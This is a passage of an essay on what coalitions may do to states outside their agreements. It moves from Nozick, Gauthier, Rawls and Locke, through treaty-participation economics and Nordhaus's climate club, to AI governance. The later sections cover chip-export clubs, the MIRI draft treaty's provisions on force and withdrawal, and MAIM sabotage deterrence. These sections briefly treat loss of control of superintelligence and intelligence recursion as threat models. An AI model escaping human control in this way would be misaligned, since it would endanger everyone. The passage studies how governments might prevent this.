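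The ban covers only what independents do to clients. If two independents agree to settle a dispute between themselves by reading tea leaves, the agency may not interfere. Nozick also has difficulty with cumulative risks. If each independent imposes a tiny risk and only the total is dangerous, the others may forbid the total, but nobody is entitled to choose which independents must stop. This is a problem for agreements on fishing or pollution, where many actors together usually cause the damage.

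### An example of a compensated ban

The fifth step depends on Nozick's principle of compensation. In his example, a man with epilepsy might drive all his life without an accident, but other people may still protect themselves by forbidding him to drive. Because nearly everyone drives, the ban puts him at a disadvantage, and those who benefit from it must compensate him for that.

Suppose his car would cost him $5,000 a year, and taxis for the same trips would cost $8,000. Because he saves the cost of the car, his neighbors owe him only the $3,000 difference each year, or $3 each if there are 1,000 of them. If the extra safety is worth only $2 to each of them, they will not want to pay, and Nozick thinks the ban should not go ahead.

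The principle does not require compensation for everyone who loses from a ban. A man who plays Russian roulette on other people is owed nothing for being stopped. A manufacturer who may not use a dangerous process is owed nothing for his lost profits if he has other ways to earn a living. If the process were his only possible livelihood, Nozick thinks he should perhaps be compensated.

The outsider also may not charge what his restraint is worth to others. Suppose the neighbors value the extra safety at $50 each. The driver could perhaps bargain for nearly $50,000, but Nozick would still give him $3,000. The bargain would leave the neighbors no better off than if he did not exist, and Nozick compares such deals to paying a blackmailer for silence. Applied to states, the principle would deprive the last holdout of its bargaining power, since a state whose activity endangers others could claim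 no more than its own loss. Japan, by contrast, negotiated the amount it received for agreeing to stop hunting seals at sea under the 1911 treaty.

Varden raises the main objection to this step. If the independents have no right to use their own procedures, the ban takes nothing from them that was theirs, so there is nothing to compensate. If they do have that right, paying them is no substitute for their consent, at least for a libertarian who thinks that people may give up their rights only voluntarily. Nozick had foreseen this dilemma and called it "too short", because people might have a right to forbid something only if they pay compensation.

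Such conditional rights are possible, but Nozick needs a reason to believe in this one, and he admits that he has neither derived the principle nor worked out its details. The objection matters most for moderately risky things that ordinary people do, such as driving. It does not help the man playing Russian roulette, because he had no right to do that anyway. So the objection leaves Nozick's case for stopping grave risks intact but weakens his account of what the group owes in return.

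### Free-riders and Gauthier's proviso

An outsider who endangers no one may still benefit from others' restraint. Herbert Hart and John Rawls proposed that people who benefit from a fair cooperative scheme have a duty to do their share. If the participants could enforce that duty, they could compel free-riders to join.

Nozick replies with the example of a neighborhood whose residents take turns spending a day playing records and telling stories over a public address system. You have enjoyed listening for 138 days, and now it is your turn. Nozick thinks you may refuse, because you never asked for the broadcasts and might prefer to give them up and keep your day. He also thinks nobody may throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it.

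Nozick's entertainment example favors his argument because people can do without entertainment. Hardly anyone would sincerely turn down clean air or protection from attack, and a person who accepts them but refuses to contribute looks more like a cheat. But Nozick also points out that an outsider may gain less than the others, or may want a different scheme. Japan wanted a different scheme when it made its counteroffer on the sealing rules. Even if Japan owed something, the other governments were not entitled to decide alone how much.

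In *Morals by agreement*, the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1986) sets a rule for how cooperators may treat people with whom they have no agreement. They may not better themselves by making others worse off. He calls this rule the *proviso*, after Locke's condition that anyone who takes something from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Failing to help someone does not violate the proviso. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that whether one has made someone worse off depends on how that person would have fared in one's absence.

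Suppose five islands form a trading league and a sixth stays out. If the league stops selling grain to the sixth island, the proviso allows this exclusion because the island is no worse off than if the league did not exist. But if the league's ships also stop a seventh island from delivering grain, the sixth is worse off than it would be without the league. This is coercion, and the league may not use it to extract better terms. The proviso makes an exception for harm that is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself, so the five islands could impose a blockade if the sixth were poisoning the sea around them and nothing else would stop it.

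Gauthier's test is too lenient in one respect. The sixth island may have stopped growing grain because the league promised a steady supply. A sudden cutoff could then starve it, but the cutoff would pass the test because the league's disappearance would starve it too. It would be fairer to compare the cutoff with how the island would have fared if it had never come to rely on the league.

The proviso is also meant to produce agreements that people will keep willingly. Gauthier rejects the economist James Buchanan's proposal that bargaining start from whatever people have gained or lost by fighting and stealing. He argues that someone whose goods you have seized may be forced to accept a deal but will not keep it voluntarily. A coalition that coerces an outsider into joining may therefore have to keep monitoring the new member. In Gauthier's wider theory, cooperation is rational only where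 people can usually recognize those who would cheat.

### Rawls on outlaw states

Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), applies the social contract to relations between countries. He asks what rules both liberal and "decent" peoples would accept. Decent peoples are not democracies, but they respect human rights and consult their members. His eight principles include equality, non-intervention and the keeping of treaties. Peoples are parties to the agreements that bind them, and they may go to war in self-defense but not to pursue their interests.

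Rawls calls countries that refuse to follow such rules *outlaw states*. They are willing to go to war for advantage, or they systematically violate the human rights of their own people. Rawls thinks other peoples need not tolerate them. He first suggests public criticism, refusal of economic aid and exclusion from beneficial cooperation. He permits war to resist an outlaw state's aggression and, in grave cases, to stop its abuses at home.

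Roberts argues that Rawls's account of force is closer to Kant's than to that of Michael Walzer, the just war theorist Rawls said he was following. Rawls's outlaw state is similar to Kant's unjust enemy, since in both cases other states respond to a government that has shown it will not live at peace.

In Rawls's theory, a country does not become an outlaw by declining to sign a particular treaty. If it is peaceful and respects human rights, the principle of non-intervention protects it. Rawls has no category for such a country when its industry or research endangers everyone else. A coalition could argue that the country shows the same disregard for others as an aggressor, but this would add to Rawls's theory, and the coalition would also have to explain why carelessness deserves the same response as aggression.

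### From persons to states

Hobbes and Locke both compare states to people without a government. Hobbes says that kingdoms "justly" weaken their neighbors by open force and secret arts because they have no other way to be safe. Locke says that independent rulers are in a state of nature whether or not they are in league with each other, and that only an agreement to form a single political body ends it. A treaty is more like a bargain between two men who meet in the woods. They must keep their word, but they gain no authority over a third man. On this view, a coalition has only those rights against a non-party that each member already had.

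The comparison is weakest on territory. The independent in Nozick's account lives among the agency's clients, and the agency restricts only what he does to them. A non-party has its own territory, and Locke notes that states have given up their claims to each other's land by agreement. A coalition that forbids an activity inside a non-party's borders therefore claims more authority than Nozick's agency does, unless the activity endangers people outside those borders. If the danger reaches everyone, Kant's point about unavoidable neighbors applies to the whole world, and the non-party can no longer move away.

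A state is also made up of many people. The punishment Locke describes falls on the person who did the wrong, but an embargo or a bombing raid also hurts people who had no say in their government's decision. Locke saw this problem in war, and gave even a just conqueror power only over those who had taken part in the unjust fighting. A coalition following his reasoning would aim at the officials, companies and facilities responsible, and would need a stronger justification for anything that hurts the whole population.

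Power is much more unequal among states than among people. Hobbes thought that even the weakest man could kill the strongest, perhaps while he slept, so everyone had a reason to make peace. A small country often cannot threaten a great power, so a great power may feel safe enough to ignore any agreement. Inequality also makes Nozick's compensation unreliable, because the independents give up their means of defense and depend on the agency to protect them from its own clients. Ukraine, for example, gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

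The lack of a neutral judge is the most serious difficulty. Locke conceded that people are biased when they judge their own cases. His remedy was a government, but states have none above them. Nozick describes two groups that each consider their own procedures reliable and the other's very dangerous. They may not agree on a way to settle the question, and both may prefer fighting to losing. Nozick offers no solution. His dominant agency acts on its own judgment, which it can enforce because it is stronger.

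A coalition can reduce this difficulty but not remove it. Nozick holds that people may resist a system of justice until someone shows them that it is reliable and fair. A coalition could try to meet that standard by publishing its evidence, letting the non-party answer it, and putting the question to experts or judges whom both sides helped to choose. Kant's argument requires more, because he allows neighbors to compel a refuser only into an order whose courts treat him as an equal. A coalition that appointed all the judges and held all the votes could not use that argument.

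### What each argument allows against outsiders

If an outsider merely free-rides, most of these arguments allow the coalition only to exclude it. Locke lets people form a community and leave the rest as they were. Gauthier lets them withhold their own trade. The argument from fairness would justify compelling the outsider, but only if the coalition could show that the outsider owes the particular share demanded of it. Hobbes would permit the coalition to attack the outsider, but he would equally permit the outsider to attack the coalition, so he gives neither side a justification that the other has reason to accept.

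Nozick would allow the coalition to stop an outsider that imposes a serious risk before anyone is hurt, and so would Gauthier if the coalition cannot otherwise avoid becoming worse off. Kant's section 56 lends some support to this, although he was thinking of armies. These arguments depend on the danger, so they apply equally to a party to the agreement that secretly does the same thing. They allow the coalition to make the outsider stop the dangerous activity, but not to make it join or to punish it for refusing. Only Kant's argument about neighbors would justify compelling someone to join, and he declined to apply it to states.

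None of these writers settles how likely the harm must be before force is justified. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers is an easy case. Nozick also imagined a gun with 100,000 chambers, where the answer is much less obvious. He considered several ways of deciding which risks people may forbid, and concluded that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory.

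## The exclusion view: making membership worth more than refusal

Even if a coalition has no right to make law for outsiders or to use force on those who merely stay out, it still controls its own trade. The exclusion view holds that it should use that control to make joining more beneficial than staying out. No authority above states can make them keep an agreement that leaves them worse off, so an agreement lasts only while each member is better off inside it. Most work on this view is by economists, who usually ask what an outsider would gain or lose by joining and leave aside whether it has a duty to join.

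A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that every party prefers to keep and no outsider prefers to join. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, call these conditions by their usual names, *internal stability* and *external stability*. External stability means only that membership has stopped growing, which is no advantage to the coalition, since it would often like more members.

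### Why large agreements shrink

The economist Scott Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked how many countries a self-enforcing treaty can keep as members. In the simplest form of his model, each country that restrains itself bears a cost c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit b. Because b is smaller than c, no country gains by restraining itself alone.

If a hundred identical countries, with c = 2.5 and b = 1, all restrain themselves, each gets 100 − 2.5 = 97.5. If none does, each gets nothing. But a country that drops out while the other 99 continue gets more, 99, because c is no longer deducted from its benefits.

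Barrett assumes that the members of a treaty decide together and do what is best for them as a group. With k members, restraint leaves each of them with kb − c, so they will go through with it only if k is at least c/b. Here c/b is 2.5, so the treaty needs three members to be worth keeping. It also stops growing at three:

- With three members, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by carrying on, so they would give up and the leaver would get 0. Nobody leaves.
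- A fourth country gets 3 while it stays out, and would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining. Nobody joins.
- With four members, any one of them can leave and count on the other three to continue, which raises its payoff from 1.5 to 3. A treaty of fifty starts to shrink for the same reason.

In general, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number at or above c/b, regardless of how many countries there are. Three members produce a total gain of 292.5, nearly all of which goes to the 97 outsiders. Full cooperation would produce 9,750.

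The members of a larger treaty could threaten to abandon all restraint if anyone left. The threat would deter any country that believed it, but it is not credible. If one of the hundred left, each of the other 99 would lose a payoff of 96.5 by carrying out the threat, so they would do better to meet again and overlook the departure. Barrett therefore counts only threats that the members, as a group, would still want to carry out after a country left.

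His most discouraging result is that fewer countries join a treaty when there is more to gain from it. If the cost of restraint in the example rises to 99.5, all hundred countries join, because the treaty is not worth keeping with only 99. But each then gains only 0.5, for a world total of 50. Diamantoudi and her co-authors find much the same with a richer model of pollution. Large coalitions form when cutting pollution is cheap, but most countries would then have cut it anyway.

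In Barrett's model, the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left the treaty. A treaty that can deter members from leaving can therefore also deter them from cheating, without further measures.

Real treaties have many more than three members. The average environmental agreement has 25, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. One explanation is that many of these agreements require little beyond what their members would have done anyway. Harstad offers a more hopeful explanation for climate treaties that limit emissions but don't cover investment in clean technology. If a country deserts such a treaty, the rest sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to come back. During a short agreement nobody invests much, because whoever has the most clean technology will have to promise the deepest cuts in the next round. This hurts everyone, including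 the deserter, so countries have a reason to stay. Under some conditions, this mechanism supports a much larger coalition. But it depends on members expecting the deserter to return soon, which they could hardly expect of a government that rejected the whole agreement.

### The tipping point

Exclusion lets the coalition withhold a benefit from outsiders. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each outsider loses g for every member. When m other countries are in, a country gets b(m + 1) − c if it joins and bm − gm if it stays out. Joining is at least as good as staying out when gm ≥ c − b, or m ≥ (c − b)/g. If c − b is 1.5 and g is 0.05, that happens once 30 other countries are in.

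| Other countries in the agreement | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 50 | 48.5 | 47.5 |
| 99 | 97.5 | 94.05 |

The tipping point is thirty members. With fewer, each country prefers to stay out, and the agreement shrinks to the original three or to nobody. With more, each new member makes staying out worse for the rest, until all hundred have joined. Both outcomes are stable, and the countries could end up in either. In the good outcome, where every country joins, the coalition never has to exclude anyone.

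The coalition can reach the tipping point with a *minimum participation clause*, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until a set number of states have ratified it. If the clause requires 31 ratifications, a state that ratifies early risks nothing, because it has no obligations until 30 others have ratified. In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997), a credible threat of trade sanctions combined with such a clause can sustain full cooperation.

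Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested this in a laboratory. Groups of players voted on whether to make trade depend on contributing to a common good. In one version, a single vote was enough to link the two for everybody. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Groups tried the link more often under the first rule but failed more often to get everyone to contribute, and they did better overall under the second.

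The calculation so far assumes that members lose nothing by excluding outsiders, which is rarely true. If a member also loses 0.05 from each closed border, a country thinking of joining must count what it will lose by cutting off the remaining outsiders, and the tipping point rises from 30 to 65. (The exact condition is that m must reach (c − b)/2g plus half the number of other countries, or 15 + 49.5.) A country with no idea what the others will do might guess that half of them will join. That guess is a reason to join if the tipping point is 30, but a reason to stay out if it is 65.

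The members must also prefer to carry out the exclusion if an outsider stays out despite the threat. If each member would rather keep selling to the outsider and leave the boycott to the others, the outsider will expect this and ignore the threat. Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied a threatened embargo in a model with two kinds of country. For some parameter values, the embargo would have sustained an agreement among all countries, but the members would not have wanted to impose it. Payments among the members sometimes solved this problem. For other values, the embargo was unnecessary or did harm.

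Finally, the penalty has to be large enough for the restraint the agreement requires. If restraint costs 6 instead of 2.5, and members lose nothing by excluding outsiders, a country benefits from joining only if at least 100 others are in the agreement, but there are only 99 other countries.

### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) sets out the best-known plan of this kind. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide, such as $25 a ton, which each could reach with a tax or tradable permits. They would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing them caused much pollution.

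Many earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon released in making them. Nordhaus meant his tariff to bring countries into the agreement, and he thought a tax based on carbon would put too little pressure on foreign governments. Coal-fired power plants, for instance, are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a carbon tax on its exports would barely affect those plants.

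Tariffs also help solve the problem of bluffing, because a large importer can gain from imposing a small tariff. Foreign sellers lower their prices somewhat to keep their customers, and the importer's government collects the revenue. If the tariff is small enough, these gains outweigh the harm to the importer's consumers. Nordhaus contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which also raise energy prices in Europe.

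He tested the club on a model of the world economy with 15 regions, using four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. In one example, the carbon price is $25, the tariff is 4 percent, and all the other rich countries have joined. Joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year without the tariff, but with it the United States gains $44.1 billion. Most of that difference comes from the tariffs it would collect from the remaining outsiders, and less from avoiding tariffs itself. The revenue must shrink as outsiders join, so a late joiner's main incentive is to avoid the tariffs.

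The results across the model depended heavily on how much the club asked:

| Carbon price per ton | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Any, with no tariff | No region joins |
| $12.50 or $25 | All or nearly all join with tariffs of 2 or 3 percent |
| $50 | The club gets over 90 percent of the possible gains with a tariff of 5 percent or more |
| $100 | Most regions stay out and accept the penalty, and even a 10 percent tariff does not bring everyone in |

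A higher carbon price makes joining more expensive but leaves the penalty unchanged, so more countries choose the penalty. At medium tariffs, a club that required a $100 carbon price achieved a lower global average price than one that required $50. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no penalty for staying out. When Nordhaus started the model with its original members, their coalition collapsed in every run.

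### Criticism of the climate club

Nordhaus assumed that countries would first amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. Barrett and Dannenberg do not find that promise credible. Countries keep their tariffs low mainly because they expect others to retaliate if they raise them, so a large country facing a penalty tariff has strong reason to retaliate too. Once outsiders can do so, each closed border harms both sides, as in the example where the tipping point rose to 65. Barrett and Dannenberg add that Nordhaus's method hides the tipping point. It finds a stable club by trying out changes in membership, but does not show whether countries would join regardless of what others did or only if they expected most others to join.

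Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, answered much of this criticism by changing the order of events. In their model, a core group forms the club first, the other countries then decide whether to join, and non-members may retaliate with tariffs of their own. All countries still join if the core does not ask for too much. A core of the European Union and the United States could ask for a carbon price of $53 a ton, which would cut global emissions by 18.6 percent. With China in the core, the club could ask for $89 and cut emissions by 28 percent, about two thirds of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. Which countries start the club therefore matters more than how many do. The calculation still assumes the core's commitment, and persuading the United States, the European Union and China to commit is most of the political problem.

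In an article on enforcing climate treaties, Barrett warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility. He prefers separate agreements for different gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it.

Legitimacy is a problem for Nordhaus's club because its members raise tariffs on outsiders to hurt them until they join, whereas members of an ordinary trade agreement lower tariffs on one another. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore call the club a coercive trade agreement. Using only rewards would be gentler, but tariffs are already low, so members could offer little by cutting them further. Nordhaus wrote that his method should not be used "for every worthy initiative" because of the danger to open trade.

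### The European Union's carbon border charge

The nearest thing to a climate club in force is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 1, 2026, importers of cement, iron and steel, aluminum, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide released in making them. Importers pay by buying certificates, which the EU will start selling in February 2027 for 2026 imports. The charge covers only a few percent of the emissions in the first year and rises to the full amount by 2034, while European producers gradually lose the free pollution permits they get now.

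The charge makes foreign producers pay roughly what European ones pay, and does not punish a country for refusing to join an agreement. It does create one incentive of the kind Nordhaus wanted. An importer can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a government that taxes its own steelmakers keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's results suggest that most of the cut in emissions would have to come from this incentive. They calculated what border taxes on carbon could achieve if countries designed them as well as possible but did not use them to press other governments. The taxes closed only 3.4 percent of the gap between what countries do on their own and what they would do under a worldwide carbon price. Border taxes miss much of the world's pollution because it comes from things that nobody exports, and when they lower the demand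 for fuel, its price falls and other countries burn more of it. The taxes in the model are also based on the average emissions in a foreign firm's country, which gives a single firm no reason to become cleaner. The EU's charge gives firms more reason to do so, because importers can report the actual emissions of the plant that made the goods.

### Chips in return for membership

Several proposals for AI use the same logic. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested an international organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, as meeting agreed safety standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell them specialized AI chips. The import ban would have the weakness that Nordhaus saw in carbon duties, since it would put little pressure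 on a country that builds AI for its own army or citizens rather than for export.

The British researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most capable AI. The main benefit of membership would be the supply of chips rather than access to customers.

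The MIRI draft treaty goes further. In the website version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The rule cannot bind non-parties, so parties would enforce it mainly by refusing to sell to them. Parties would normally deny them AI chips and the machines for making those chips. Parties would also need permission to sell them other chips made with the 28-nanometer process or anything finer, including many unrelated to AI.

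The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that these rules would make refusal "a visible, difficult, losing bet". American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory these chips use. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, the team thinks no other country could make up-to-date AI chips. A country that refused to join would have only the chips it already had, which wear out and become obsolete. Members could keep running existing AI systems and use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poor members would get technical help. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-member countries, so that companies there could not undercut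 firms that followed the rules.

In the hundred-country model, every member's trade was worth the same, and 30 members had to join before refusing became worse than joining. With chips, a handful of suppliers could impose nearly the whole loss on outsiders on the first day, and Peru joining would add almost nothing. This makes the coalition easier to start but also fragile, because one supplier that kept selling could undo the exclusion.

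Suppliers would have a reason to keep selling. A tariff brings in money, but under an export ban ASML and TSMC would lose sales for the benefit of everyone else, and their governments would have to want the ban enough to accept that. A government that believed superintelligence would kill its citizens might accept the loss readily, but one that had joined mainly to please Washington might look for exceptions unless the other members shared the cost.

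What a country gives up by joining also depends heavily on its own AI industry. A state with no such industry gives up almost nothing and gets chips in return, while a state with thousands of chips and ambitious companies gives up the chance to lead the world in AI. That chance becomes more valuable as its rivals stop. In Barrett's model, a country gives up the same amount through restraint however many others join, but here it could give up more as membership grows. The club might therefore attract mostly countries that were never going to train a dangerous model.

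Belief in the danger could change this calculation. If a single refuser can cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, a government that knows this has nothing to gain from refusing. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides on a later article by Barrett, makes the general point that countries coordinate fairly easily when they know where the catastrophe begins, but the temptation to free-ride returns when they are unsure. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take, so each government can hope that its own next training run will stop safely short of it.

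### How reluctance could spread

The MIRI team concedes that a few refusals could lead to others. Companies in non-party states could charge less because they would not have to pay for safety rules and inspections. Competitors in undecided countries would then lobby against joining. Companies outside would lobby too, since they could hope for huge profits and would not have to pay for the damage if a system killed everyone. The team thinks that even firms that take the danger seriously would be wary of competing with such companies, and that reluctance "could be contagious".

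Governments could affect one another in the same way. Someone has to monitor the countries outside the agreement, and this is most expensive at the start, when there are many of them and few members to share the cost. Small states would feel the cost most and have the least experience in gathering intelligence. Skilled researchers might move to wherever their work was still legal. And if one state rushed to build superintelligence, others that had their own chips and doubted that anyone could stop it might leave the agreement and do the same.

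This is the tipping point working in reverse, because below it each refusal makes the next one easier. The team's remedy is for the United States and China to join early and pay for much of the monitoring before smaller countries have to decide. A minimum participation clause would also help, since no company would have to compete under stricter rules until most of its foreign competitors' governments were ready to adopt the same ones. The clause should name the countries that supply chips and those that own the most, because otherwise enough other countries could ratify to bring the agreement into force without them. But naming them would let any one of them block the agreement by refusing to ratify.

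The MIRI team considers it vital that every country with a very large stock of advanced chips join. It expects access to trade and technology to persuade most of them, since they depend heavily on the United States, China or both. For a country that still refuses, it recommends trade restrictions, economic sanctions and visa bans. It reserves cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware for anyone credibly moving toward superintelligence, whether or not they are party to the agreement.

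## The prevention view: stopping refusing actors by force

The prevention view holds that other states may use force to stop an outsider before it succeeds if a single success could do irreparable harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this view to AI in a 2023 *Time* article, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* mentions. He called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development and wrote that participating states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement.

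### When punishment comes too late

Most laws work by punishing people after an offense. The police can catch a bank robber and return the money, and the prospect of prison deters other robbers. This fails if nobody can punish the offender after the first offense. A refusing actor that builds a superintelligence may lose control of it, leaving nobody to punish the actor, or keep control and become too powerful to punish. The threat of losing trade is no better as a deterrent, because a government that expects superintelligence to make it rich and safe will see the loss as temporary.

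Deterrence by threatened retaliation has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other, but it may not carry over to AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why. A nuclear first strike takes resources worth I and has probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. The attacker gains V if it destroys the arsenal and suffers destruction D if it fails. Attacking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 1, D is 1,000 and π is 10 percent, V must be more than 9,010. Both sides therefore prefer to wait, and they can do so safely.

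In the paper's model of states racing to build human-level AI, waiting is dangerous because a rival that builds it will either control it and dominate everyone else, leaving nobody able to strike back, or lose control of it and ruin everyone. The model is about the race itself, but the same dangers give each state a motive to stop the others.

The case for force also depends on how likely a project is to succeed. Suppose a project is certain to produce a superintelligence, which would have a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is 800 million lives. Bombing the project would stop it but would carry a 10 percent chance of starting a war that kills ten million, an expected loss of one million, so the strike looks easy to justify. But if the project has only a one in a thousand chance of producing a superintelligence, its expected toll falls to 800,000, and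 the strike does more harm than good.

Nobody can estimate that chance well, because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to set low limits on training, but it is also a reason to distrust any government that says it must bomb a particular data center immediately.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft turns the argument for prevention into a procedure. A party may take what the draft calls *Protective Actions* if there is credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in violation of the draft's limits, or is about to start. The target can be a state or a private group, inside or outside the agreement. The article sets these conditions:

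- **Milder steps first.** Except in emergencies, the party first tries measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- **Permitted measures.** The action must be necessary and proportionate. It can be a cyber operation, the seizure of chips, the disabling of a facility or a military attack on AI hardware.
- **Limits.** The party minimizes harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not annex territory, change the regime, take resources or pursue wider military aims.
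- **Public statement.** At the start, or as soon as security permits, the party explains its purpose, names the activities and assets it is targeting, and commits itself to conditions for stopping.
- **Ending.** The party stops when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when the party itself decides that the threat has passed.
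- **Review.** The Executive Council examines every action afterwards. If it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any violation, for instance by calling for sanctions.

Similar agreements usually don't mention the use of force. Scher and colleagues prefer to be explicit because they think a clear threat deters better and written conditions make abuse harder. MIRI presents the draft as a way to avoid war. States that understood the danger might attack each other's AI projects even without an agreement, and the draft gives them inspections and a way to settle disputes before resorting to force.

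The safeguards are weakest on who decides whether to strike. Any single party may judge that the evidence is credible and that there is no time for milder steps, and the review comes only after the strike. The Council in the November version needs consensus, so it could hardly censure an American or Chinese strike without the consent of the country that carried it out. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has a more independent review, because its larger council decides by majority and reports to all the parties.

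But the website version also makes it easier to accuse someone, because it includes a presumption that anyone who trains AI beyond its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the ban's threshold. A non-party that trained a similar model from scratch would fall under the presumption, although DeepSeek-R1 is nowhere near a superintelligence. The requirement of proportionality ought to rule out bombing in such a case, but a party with other reasons to attack could use the presumption as a pretext.

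Evidence is also hardest to get about non-parties, the states against which force is most likely. Once the Council approves an inspection, a party must admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours, but a non-party has no such duty. The coalition can ask a non-party for information, but it would depend mainly on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. Both versions of the draft encourage parties to help monitor non-parties but do not require it.

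Parties promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as a provocation, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If the United States struck a project in a country friendly to China, for example, China would already have agreed not to retaliate. A non-party under attack has made no such promise. It can fire back, cut off trade or call on allies outside the coalition, and the coalition has to plan for all of this.

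Leaders may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises this problem but answers that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industry would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible for the coalition's founding governments, but less plausible for a government that joined to get chips, which may not take the danger seriously enough to risk its pilots or cities.

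### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. Older treaties have similar clauses. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

During those 12 months, the departing state must help the others make sure that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. Under supervision, it must either move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into the control of someone the Council approves, or make the hardware permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. After the state leaves, it remains open to Protective Actions like any other non-party.

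A state that leaves because it wants to build superintelligence has little reason to hand over its chips before it goes. But keeping them would break a duty it had accepted, and under the Vienna Convention a state that leaves a treaty must still answer for duties it acquired as a party. The other parties could then use countermeasures, which they may not use against a state that never joined. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently disable the clusters, or the parties could keep important data centers in third countries that could seize them.

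The rule may also discourage states from joining. A government that has thousands of chips and doubts that the agreement will last can stay out and keep them. If it joins and later changes its mind, it has to give them up.

### Sabotage without a treaty

States might also threaten one another's AI projects without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that kept the superpowers from attacking each other. In Delaney's summary (*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*), the three forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence, and will use force to stop the rival.

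The threatened measures would start with covert interference and cyberattacks and could end with physical attacks on data centers or power supplies. A government that knew its project was vulnerable would avoid the kinds of AI development that alarmed its rivals. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs a better one.

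This arrangement has no parties or non-parties. Any state that can spy on and damage another's data centers can enforce it, and any state with a large AI project is a possible target. In its simplest form it needs no treaty, because it relies on what frightened governments would do anyway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says countries may end up in such a regime by default. But it gives weak states no protection of their own, and it includes no general ban on advanced AI, so two great powers that tolerated each other's progress could both keep advancing.

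In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states should make this regime more orderly by discussing which activities would provoke sabotage and by letting one another verify the activity in their data centers. They also expect the regime to make treaties possible, because wary rivals are unlikely to agree to a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations.

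A proposal published in 2026 would add an international organization that controls most of the computing power used for advanced AI. It would gather the chips at a few monitored sites, far from cities, and develop AI there under supervision. A minority of the members, perhaps 30 percent, could shut the sites down remotely. As a last resort, individual states could still attack the sites, including if someone captured the organization itself. This would prevent any single government from protecting its own project by blocking a vote, which remains possible under the MIRI draft.

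Under the proposal, France, Britain or other willing states would also press reluctant countries to join by announcing in advance what AI development they might attack. This conflicts with the rule that a treaty is void if a state joined because of an unlawful threat of force. The coerced states might therefore be able to disown the organization's founding agreement once they felt strong enough.

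### Would threats of sabotage work?

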